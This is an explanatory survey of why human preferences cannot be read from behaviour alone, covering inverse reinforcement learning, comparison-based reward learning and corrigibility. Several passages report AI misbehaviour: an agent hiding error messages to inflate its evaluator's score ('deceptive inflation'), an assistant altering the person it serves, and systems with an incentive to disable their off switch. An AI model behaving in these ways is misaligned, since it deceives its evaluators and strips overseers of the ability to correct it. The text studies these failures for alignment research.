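2. The *greedy* planner p_g takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Let R_π(s, a) be 1 if a is the action that π takes in state s, and 0 otherwise. The highest-reward action in every state is then the one the person takes, so p_g(R_π) = π.
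3. For any planner p, define its negative by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The *anti-greedy* planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Paired with −R_π, it gives (−p_g)(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

The same double negation works for every compatible pair, since (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The sensible account of the chess player therefore has a counterpart in which she wants to lose but chooses her moves as if she wanted to win. Both pairs predict the same moves, but an assistant that plays in her place and maximizes the inferred reward would try to win under the first and lose under the second.

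| Pair | Account of the player | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible p and R | She wants to win and misjudges positions | Plays to win |
| p_π and 0 | She wants nothing and moves by rote | Makes any moves at all |
| p_g and R_π | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes | Copies her, mistakes included |
| −p_g and −R_π | She always does what she least wants | Makes any moves but hers |
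| −p and −R | She wants to lose and plans backwards | Plays to lose |

Only the last pair reliably leads to the worst outcome. The greedy pair produces an imitator, which may be useless as a chess coach but does no worse than the person it imitates.

### Why more observations do not help

Further experiments do not settle whether the player was trying to win. An experimenter might offer her money for winning, or find her a weaker opponent. If she then plays better, she may not really have been trying before, but her reward function may also include the money, and her planner may include nerves, boredom and the effect of a prize on her concentration. All the experiments can be combined into one large environment whose states record which experiment is under way. A policy for this environment specifies what she would do in every experiment, and Theorem 1 applies to it just as it did to a single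 game.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post on the idealized version of the problem, imagines an observer who can place a person in any simulated world, with false memories of their life so far. Even this would only reveal more of π, which the theorem already treats as known. (With a rational demonstrator, more environments do remove much of the ambiguity.)

Shah and colleagues add the assumption that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily from one task to the next, but it doesn't rule out the mirror pair. If a planner p with rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃ explains someone's behaviour in three tasks, then −p with −R₁, −R₂ and −R₃ explains it equally well.

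### Is the sensible explanation the simplest?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise using *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x.

Complexity depends on the programming language. A program in one language can be run in another by adding a translator, so complexity differs between the two languages by at most the length of the translator, but a translator can be very long. The theorem has to exclude some languages, because one could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the sensible account of the chess player and every other pair needs an enormous program.

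It does so by listing the conversions used above: computing π from a pair and then building one of the three degenerate pairs from π, and negating both halves of a pair. Each takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions adds more than c bits. Two results follow.

By Proposition 7, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with π. Let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair, with complexity K. Applying p to R gives π, and converting π into each degenerate pair adds at most c bits. Each degenerate pair therefore has a complexity between K and K + c. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,100.

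A pair and its mirror differ in complexity by at most c (Proposition 8). Negation is one of the listed conversions, so K(−p, −R) is at most K(p, R) + c. Negating again restores the original pair, so K(p, R) is at most K(−p, −R) + c.

Other measures of simplicity fail in similar ways. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent in half the states and greedy in the others. Penalizing computing time does not help either, because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than π itself.

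In machine learning, the counterpart of Occam's razor is *regularization*, which penalizes complicated models during training. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's forum version of the argument, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every form of regularization. He still took it as a sign that regularization would not be enough.

Neither proposition shows that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. Proposition 7 would still hold if the sensible pair were the simplest and the degenerate pairs were up to c bits more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann instead conjecture that the sensible pair's complexity is not close to the minimum (Conjecture 9), and they give three arguments for this.

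They argue first that a sensible pair contains a great deal of detail that the degenerate pairs lack. For example, thinking of an arbitrary number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for goods. A full account must include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which answers to a well-known gambling puzzle are rational, or change their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

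The first argument has a gap, because one object can contain more information than another without needing a longer program. The shortest program that prints a century of planetary positions probably contains the planets' masses and the law of gravity, so it would need to be only slightly longer to print the forces between the planets too. In the same way, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might consist of some goals and a flawed method of pursuing them. The sensible pair would then be complex, but no more complex than the behaviour.

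Whether human behaviour is like this is an empirical question about brains. A brain may have no single component that holds its goals. Someone would then have to decide which of its many mechanisms count as goals and which as sources of error, and specifying that decision would take extra bits. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2018, complained that its claims about human behaviour had no experimental support. Conjecture 9 remains plausible but unproved.

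### How much a few bits are worth

A simplicity prior gives a pair of complexity K a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. A pair that is ten bits simpler than another is about a thousand times as probable, and one that is twenty bits simpler is about a million times as probable. Two pairs can therefore have "comparable complexity" in the sense of Proposition 8 and still have very unequal probabilities.

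Suppose only the sensible pair and its mirror remain, and the mirror has probability w. The expected reward function is then (1 − w)·R + w·(−R) = (1 − 2w)·R. If the sensible pair is one bit shorter, w is 1/3 and the expected reward is R/3. An assistant that maximizes R/3 chooses the same actions as one that is certain of R. If the mirror is one bit shorter, the expected reward is −R/3 and the assistant does the opposite of what the person wants. Proposition 8 does not determine which pair is shorter. Most languages express "choose the highest" and "choose the lowest" about equally briefly, so which pair is shorter may depend on an arbitrary feature of the language.

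In ordinary prediction, such arbitrariness matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually outweigh any fixed number of bits if the competing theories make different predictions. The pairs here make the same predictions, so data never change the odds between them.

The degenerate pairs raise a separate difficulty. The zero reward doesn't affect the choices of an assistant that maximizes expected reward, because it adds nothing to the sum for any action. But the greedy pair favors imitating the person. If it is twenty bits shorter than the sensible pair, it has about a million times the weight, and the assistant will copy the person in most situations. The size of the difference in length therefore matters for the degenerate pairs, while only its sign matters for the mirror pair.

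One objection to the simplicity argument is that it may prove too much, because it also applies to physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, but they could equally suppose that the universe began empty and obeys a law that lists everything that ever happens. This degenerate pair is also within a few bits of the simplest one, yet physicists still rely on Occam's razor. Armstrong replies in a later forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, by comparing general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. A physicist can use either, since people use the theory only to predict. An assistant also has to act on the reward function it infers, so what it does depends on which of the pairs with identical predictions it chooses.

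That reply is strongest for the mirror pair. Physics offers a similar case to the degenerate pairs, because a law that merely lists events can't be used to work out what would have happened under different conditions. Engineers need to work that out, and they use ordinary physical laws to do it.

### Looking inside the head

A policy describes only what a person does, but a brain scan might show how she decided to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this possibility using a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the shared cards. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely. He has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

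Her decision procedure could distinguish the two. In one version, a program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents that chance. The variables in a brain have no names, and a researcher who labels a pattern of neural activity "what she hopes for" has already assumed part of what the scan was supposed to show.

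Even a complete and correctly labelled account of an agent's mechanism can fail to settle what the agent wants. Armstrong describes a machine whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the switch is pressed again, and so on. One could equally say that the machine wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, that it wants to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or that the switch changes what it enjoys. This machine is so simple that there may be no answer. A human brain has far more structure, which may well favour some accounts over others.

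The ambiguity gets more dangerous if an assistant can alter the person it is trying to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann model an assistant that can leave someone alone or turn her into a perfect maximizer of any reward function it chooses. It assigns a high probability to her still wanting what she wanted before, and a small probability to her wanting whatever the change would make her pursue. If the new reward is easy enough to satisfy, that small probability can make the change look worthwhile. Even an assistant that is sure of her original reward gains by intervening, because it can make her maximize that reward perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model does not include concepts such as mental integrity or self-determination.

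### Charity and other normative assumptions

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Theorem 1 implies that they cannot be doing this from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation cannot establish these assumptions. They connect this with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows purely from statements about what is.

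Philosophers of language had already met the same difficulty. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who meets speakers of a completely unknown language. The sentences a speaker accepts depend on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes. If a friend calls a passing ketch a yawl, she may have misjudged the rigging or may use the word "yawl" differently. Davidson's solution was a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter should assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.

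David Lewis's 1974 paper of the same name is even closer to the problem here. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that Karl should mostly believe and want what he ought to, given the life he has led.

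The first principle excludes the indifferent and anti-rational planners, because neither acts for good reasons. It does not exclude the greedy pair, because a person who wants to make exactly the moves she makes has a good reason for each one. The second principle does, because hardly anyone wants an arbitrary list of chess moves for its own sake. A designer therefore needs assumptions about desires as well as rationality.

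Both philosophers thought charity was part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. If they are right, no one could want the exact opposite of everything she competently pursues, and the worst-case bound counts an environment that could never be real. Armstrong partly agrees. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he treats having preferences as an interpretation that observers adopt, and compares it with Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which one treats something as an agent in order to predict it. Armstrong's purpose is different, because an assistant needs to know which preferences to satisfy.

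Either way, an engineer has to write the assumptions down. In the debate under Armstrong's post, one commenter thought a few obvious ones would be enough. For example, someone who takes a knife from a kitchen drawer and makes a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself, surely does not have the negated reward function. Armstrong answered that such facts rule out the degenerate cases but leave a vast number of wrong reward functions that are simpler than the right one, and that adding enough facts to exclude them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. Neither side tested this on data. The exchange also did not settle how wrong the remaining reward functions would be, and a somewhat wrong one may be good enough for many purposes.

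Vanessa Kosoy's measure of agency, which she discusses in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), expresses the assumption of competence mathematically. A policy's score for a possible goal is the length in bits of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the policy does, minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal. Roughly, a high score means that the policy achieves the goal better than any short program could.

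All the unwanted pairs score badly on this measure. Every policy does equally well under a reward of zero, including a trivial program, so the score is about zero. Describing R_π takes about as many bits as describing π, so the subtraction cancels any apparent skill. Under a negated reward, a competent person does worse than almost any short program. The measure also gives the intended answer for the chess player. A program that resigns on the first move always loses, so "she wants to lose" explains nothing about her play, whereas winning even a few games against beginners takes some skill.

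Readers of Kosoy's post found two weaknesses. The first is that even a very capable agent may get a low score, because a brute-force search for the best action is a short program. Kosoy replied that this version is a toy model and that a realistic one would also count computing time. The second concerns her conjecture that a high score determines the goal essentially uniquely. A reader pointed out that one can change the goal in situations the agent always avoids without affecting its behaviour, and Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. This ambiguity is milder than a reversed reward, but it matters if an assistant enters situations the person never entered.

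### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested how much a modest normative assumption can achieve. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid temptations, or were over- or underconfident about where their steps would lead. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to stand in for the planner. They then measured what percentage of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function.

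| Method | True reward, average over all types |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisy but unbiased | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem's ambiguity in practice. The method that learned both halves from scratch predicted behaviour best, but its inferred rewards were almost worthless. On new maps it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the same method with a near-optimal start. Yet its reward score was 2.6 per cent for all twelve types, which suggests that the inferred reward hardly depended on whose behaviour the network was trained on.

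Either assumption raised the result to nearly 90 per cent. Treating the rewards for some tasks as known is also a normative assumption, because somebody has to be sure what the person wanted in those tasks. Starting from a near-optimal planner assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This suited the experiment because most of the simulated people were close to optimal.

The flexible planners, which were learned by a neural network, were less accurate than an exact planning routine when the person planned perfectly. They recovered 87 to 89 per cent of the reward, compared with 98.1 per cent for the exact routine. But the exact routine assumed near-perfect choices, and it recovered only 8.7 per cent for a noisy person without other biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need a middle way between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists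 know about particular biases. They had no human subjects, and their methods assume that a person has the same biases in every task, which they call a strong assumption.

If the observer knows the bias, irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example with two rewards close to a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified comes from not knowing the planner, so a known flaw in the planner need not add to it.

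Most recent work adds assumptions about human psychology. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) starts from evidence that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, shaped by habit and by what catches their attention. It tries to estimate these biases from people's behaviour. For instance, a driver who passes too close to a parked van may not have noticed it, but a standard method would infer that she doesn't mind the risk. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects this research with similar methods in economics, describes cognitive science models that separate a person's beliefs from the true state of the world. It also describes systems that learn to predict behaviour without recovering an explicit reward function. The impossibility result does not affect these systems, but an assistant can't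 work out from their predictions what to aim for.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are bad at a task because they are still learning it. An observer tries to infer the reward by watching the learner. In one version of the problem, the learner's average regret falls towards zero over time, and in the other, the learner approaches a noisy form of optimal behaviour. For each version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no such guarantees are possible for others.

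If an observer assumes that a learner gets better over time at choosing what she wants, her choices can reveal which option she prefers. Suppose she chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which is better by 0.1 per round, and her total regret after T rounds is at most √T. She can then have chosen the worse option at most 10√T times. That could be half of her choices after 400 rounds, but it is at most a tenth after 10,000, so the option she chose more often must be the better one. She cannot have been moving steadily towards the option she liked less, because her regret would then have grown in proportion to T. The observer has to assume that she is improving, since her choices would look the same if she were getting worse.

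## Learning a reward from good demonstrations or from comparisons

An observer who knows that a person is good at getting what she wants only has to infer what she wants. Under this assumption, a chess player who usually wins cannot want to lose. Her behaviour still fits many reward functions, but the differences between them are often harmless because an assistant would do the same thing under all of them.

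Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 which reward functions fit a person who always acts optimally. Let R list the reward of each state, let P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and let P_π hold the same probabilities under the person's policy π. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. The policy is optimal exactly when

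(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person collects starting from each state, so the condition means that she never gains by swapping her usual action for another. A reward of zero in every state still satisfies the condition, whatever she does.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity is between rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour in every setting (the states, actions and transition probabilities, without the reward). For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. *Experimental* ambiguity remains only because the observer has not watched the agent in the right setting. In the paper's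 example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller one at square y, which the agent sometimes passes on the way. If the agent goes to y in another maze, where y is 4 steps away and x is 11, the observer knows that y has a reward too.

An experimenter who could build any setting would need only a few settings to measure an agent's rewards. To measure a state's reward, she lets the agent choose between staying in that state forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30 per cent, the state's reward lies 30 per cent of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's. One setting can test nearly all the states at once, so about 27 settings are enough to measure 1,000 states to within 1 per cent. Nobody could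 do this to a human being, and Amin and Singh call such control unrealistic. They also simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. With rewards between 0 and 10, the best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5 on average.

### Differences that do not matter

An assistant that acts in the same setting where it watched an optimal person can copy her, so ambiguity about her reward does no harm there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test. A source of data is good enough for a task if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result, such as the same set of optimal policies. Paired environments are cases where the data fails this test.

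The best-known harmless change is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. Choose any function F of the state, with F = 0 wherever the task ends, and add γF(s′) − F(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole route the additions come to

(γF(s₀₊₁) − F(s₀)) + γ(γF(s₀₊₂) − F(s₀₊₁)) + …,

and everything cancels except −F(s₀). Every route from the same start loses the same amount, so the best route stays the best.

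Suppose a courier drives from a depot to her final stop by way of either the market or the school. Let γ be 0.9, and let F be 2 at the depot, 10 at the school and 0 elsewhere.

| Rewards | Route | Reward for each leg | Total if γ = 0.9 | Total if γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Market | 0, then 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Original | School | 5, then 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Shaped | Market | −2, then 10 | 7 | 4 |
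| Shaped | School | 12, then −10 | 3 | 6 |

The shaped rewards are very different, with 12 for the first leg to the school, but both totals fall by 2, so the courier still goes by the market. The last column is for a less patient courier who receives the same rewards for each leg. She goes by the market under the original rewards and by the school under the shaped ones, so an observer who also watches her can tell the two reward functions apart.

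### When the setting changes

Other differences matter only when the assistant has to work somewhere new. Suppose a courier can drive, which is worth 1, or take a ferry that is on time half the time. In one environment, an on-time arrival is worth 10 and a late one −10. In the other, these values are reversed because the customers are out until evening. The ferry averages 0 in both environments, so an optimal courier always drives, and even a courier who sometimes errs takes the ferry equally often in both.

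After watching her, an assistant starts work in a city where the ferry is on time 90 per cent of the time. The ferry is now worth either 8 or −8, and the demonstrations don't show which. The assistant minimizes its worst-case regret by taking the ferry with probability 7/16, which limits that regret to about 3.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the new average reward can be anything for every action whose transition probabilities have changed, however slightly. Whatever averages we pick for these actions, some reward function produces them in the new setting and still fits all the data from the old one. In the ferry example, adding k to the value of an on-time arrival and subtracting k from the value of a late one leaves the ferry's average unchanged when the odds are even, but shifts it by 0.8k in the new city.

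A small change in the odds therefore does damage only if k is huge. If all rewards lie between -10 and 10, raising the ferry's punctuality from 50 to 51 per cent shifts its average reward by at most 0.2. The theorem is worrying mainly when the new setting differs a lot from the old one or when nobody can bound the rewards.

The theorem also assumes that rewards can depend on the next state, s′. If they depend only on the current state and the action, this kind of ambiguity disappears, but potential shaping is no longer harmless, because the added term must use the average of F(s′) under the old transition probabilities and doesn't cancel under new ones.

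Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated what it takes to remove the ambiguity for rewards of this simpler kind. Their demonstrator chooses better actions more often but never rules any out, and the observer knows how random she is, which a number λ measures. The reward functions that fit her policy π are exactly

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)],

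where v can be any function of the state. With 100 states and four actions there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent facts, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 100 numbers are the v(s), which turn out to be the person's long-run value from each state.

A second demonstrator with the same rewards but a different discount factor provides more equations, as does the same person under different transition probabilities. Setting the two expressions for f equal gives 400 equations in 200 unknown values. If the two cases differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. Observing one person as she approaches a known deadline can also work. The future matters less and less to her as the deadline nears, so we can use the changes in her choices to distinguish immediate rewards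 from anticipated ones.

If the two cases are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the rewards. It may also be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience, and by a known amount.

### Means mistaken for ends

Since choices reflect both the reward in a state and what the state leads to, a learner may confuse the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with three states in which a slight confusion produces the worst possible policy. The agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step it has a small chance of reaching a middle state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

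Let M be 100 and the chance of leaving the common state 1 per cent. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, the best any policy can do. Suppose the learned reward for the middle state is 2 instead of −1, an error of 3 on a scale of about 100. Staying in the middle state then earns 2 per step in learned reward, while the round trip earns only 102/102 = 1, so the agent stays in the middle state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

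Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by the weight β in a learned reward of (1 − β)·r + β·V, where r is the true reward and V is the long-run value of a state. In this example, V is about 97 higher in the middle state than in the common one, so a weight of just over 2 per cent is enough to change the best policy into the worst. The same happens for any fixed positive weight, however small, if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is low enough.

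Potential shaping also gives an agent a bonus for reaching promising states, but it subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves and adds nothing for staying. A learner that adds V to the reward omits the subtraction, so the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly.

Ordinary reward learning can make the most extreme version of this mistake. Suppose people compare single moves and judge each by where it leads, while the learner assumes they count only the reward already received. With unlimited data, the learner learns V in place of r. The paper's preprint, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives an example from the arcade game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but the paper predicts similar failures wherever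 high rewards are hard to revisit and promising states are easy to stay in.

### Comparisons and strength of preference

Chatbot developers mostly learn rewards from people's comparisons of two outputs. They usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person picks x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))). Here u is her utility, β now measures how consistent her answers are, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With β = 1, she picks an option that is 1 unit better 73 per cent of the time and one that is 3 units better 95 per cent of the time. How often she picks the better option therefore shows how strongly she prefers it. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough such comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length determine the reward of every possible move.

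Perfectly consistent answers contain less information, because they reveal only the order of someone's preferences. Someone who always ranks A above B and B above C may value them at 10, 9 and 0, or at 10, 1 and 0. An assistant that must choose between B and a coin flip between A and C should take B in the first case and the coin flip in the second.

Pooling many people's answers creates a further difficulty, because votes don't record how strongly each person prefers an option. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer A by 1 unit, 40 per cent prefer B, and everyone votes for the option they prefer. In one environment the minority prefers B by 1 unit, so A is better on average by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the other the minority prefers B by 5 units, so B is better on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 = 1.4. The votes are 60 to 40 in both environments. An assistant that follows the majority can have a regret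 of 1.4 per person, while one that always chooses B never has more than 0.2. Choosing B with probability 7/8 gives the lowest worst-case expected regret, 0.175.

The two environments differ only in the unit of the minority's rewards. The unit did not matter when the assistant served one person, because multiplying all her rewards by 5 does not change what is best for her. But changing the minority's unit does change what is best on average for the group. Asking each person to choose between gambles would not help, because those choices don't determine the unit either.

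In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American government grants for poorer students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot stop mentioning the grants, which saves the majority a minor inconvenience but may leave the others without a way to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the answers' average utilities from consistent votes like these, even with unlimited data.

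Standard reward learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of votes that an option wins against the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from each option's average utility are drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because the grants matter enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

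A learner can at least detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer, using a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1 per cent of cases. A model that scored each answer by the low end of its range did so in 13.4 per cent, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Such a range reveals disagreement, but an assistant could not tell from it whether the minority in the voting example cares by 1 unit or by 5.

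If those voters were inconsistent as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with β = 1, A would win about 55 per cent of votes in the first environment and 44 per cent in the second, so the votes would distinguish the two environments. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that other environments would still look alike. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person makes one comparison. A small minority values one special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the majority values the special option at 0 and every other option at a tiny amount ε.

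Gölz and colleagues choose ε so that every option wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other. The votes then have the same distribution whichever option is special, so with many options no method is likely to find it. With β = 10 and a minority of 1 per cent, ε is about 0.002. The special option has an average utility of 0.01 and the others about 0.002, a ratio of 5. The general ratio is (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). It exceeds 1 because σ flattens out, so a very strong preference wins hardly any more votes than a fairly strong one.

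This ratio is a lower limit on a method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a vote, reaches the limit exactly. When β is large, standard training on a learned reward has a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice the limit. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β if training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as developers usually require. The exponential result depends on raters mostly comparing outputs with one that the model almost never produces, so developers can avoid this example by collecting comparisons between outputs that the model is likely to give.

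Asking each person more than one question can also help. In the example with β = 10, suppose each person compares one option with two others, and her two answers are independent given her utilities. The special option wins both comparisons 25.25 per cent of the time, while any other option wins both 25.00 per cent of the time when one of its opponents is the special option. A large enough sample would reveal the difference. Borda count and Nash learning do not use this information, and the lower limit still applies to them.

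With many answers from each person, a learner could estimate everyone's utilities separately. But it would have to assume that everyone is equally consistent, because it can't tell someone who answers carefully from someone who cares a great deal. Numerical ratings avoid this assumption, but their average converges to the average utility only if people use the scale in the same way. Asking what people would pay provides a common unit but gives more weight to the rich, which would be a serious flaw in a study of Pell Grants.

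### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a single consistent evaluator may not know what she is judging, because an agent that installs software or browses the web does much of its work out of her sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that can hide error messages while it installs a program. The evaluator sees a screen without errors and has to guess whether the agent left the system alone or hid a failed installation. In their model, she forms a belief about what happened and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief.

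Suppose that leaving the system alone is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. If the evaluator sees a clean screen and thinks it equally likely that the agent left the system alone or hid a failure, she values the outcome at −3. An agent whose installation has failed can therefore raise its score from −5 to −3 by hiding the error, even though the true value falls to −6. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They prove that if standard training produces a policy that is not truly optimal, the policy shows deceptive inflation, *overjustification* or both. Overjustification means accepting a worse true result to make a good impression, for example by filling the screen with needlessly detailed logs.

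A better learner could take the evaluator's beliefs into account, but it would learn from the clean screens only that the two possible outcomes average −3. The outcomes could be worth 0 and −6 in one environment, or −6 and 0 in another. The feedback is consistent with both environments, although common sense rules out the second. If an installation fails, the agent should show the error in the first environment and hide it in the second.

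Feedback from an evaluator with different beliefs can distinguish the two environments. If something else on the screen makes her 90 per cent sure that the agent left the system alone, her valuation is −0.6 in the first environment and −5.4 in the second. In general, a change in the returns does not affect the feedback if every expected value under the evaluator's beliefs stays the same. Lang and colleagues prove that when the learner knows those beliefs, the feedback determines the returns up to such changes and an added constant. In some cases no such changes are possible and the feedback determines the optimal policy, but in others they are large enough to allow unlimited regret.

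The learner needs to know the beliefs accurately, and real evaluators rarely state them. An evaluator who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects would give correct feedback even without seeing anything, but then she would hardly need to observe the agent. Showing evaluators more of what happened is a more practical remedy where they have time to look. (Partial observation also complicates the decision whether to switch a system off.)

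### Labels relayed through a language model

A language model that judges outputs in place of a person follows written instructions, which may be ambiguous. Suppose a developer asks a model to label comments as toxic or safe but does not mention sarcasm. One reading counts sarcastic attacks as toxic, and another counts only literal insults. The model receives the same prompt whichever reading the developer intends, so its labels have the same distribution either way.

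*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) applies the two-point bound to this situation. If the two readings disagree on a share D of comments, any classifier trained on the labels has a worst-case expected error of at least D/2. If 6 per cent of comments are sarcastic attacks, the bound is 3 per cent, however many labels the developer collects. If the instructions permit k different labels for an input, the earlier limit of 1/k on guaranteed success applies to that input.

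The amount of ambiguity can be measured without correct labels. Anahtarci counts a label as permitted if the model gives it at least a set probability, then estimates from a sample of inputs how often more than one label is permitted. In a test on Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, the lower bound was above zero for one prompt, but zero for a paraphrase of that prompt and for prompts that stated an exact rule.

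The difference between the paraphrases is a reason to interpret the measured figure cautiously. A model may split its probability between two labels because the instructions are unclear, or because it is weak and the comment is difficult. The proof also allows readings that no person would hold, such as one that counts sarcasm as toxic in some comments and safe in others for no reason. When Anahtarci wrote out two consistent readings in full, they failed the check that would have shown that the bound applies to them. The figure therefore describes one model with one prompt, and only people can confirm that the task itself is ambiguous. If it is, more labels from the same prompt will not help, but a sentence about sarcasm or a few sarcastic comments labelled by the developer could.

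## Deferring to a person who can switch the system off

An assistant that does not know what someone wants can propose an action and let her stop it. This protects her only if the assistant leaves her able to stop it. Almost any goal may give a system a reason to disable its off switch, because the system can rarely achieve the goal once it is off.

In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues proposed *corrigibility* as the property designers should aim for. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their general criteria, a corrigible system

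1. tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off,
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them,
3. tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and
4. keeps itself correctable as it develops.

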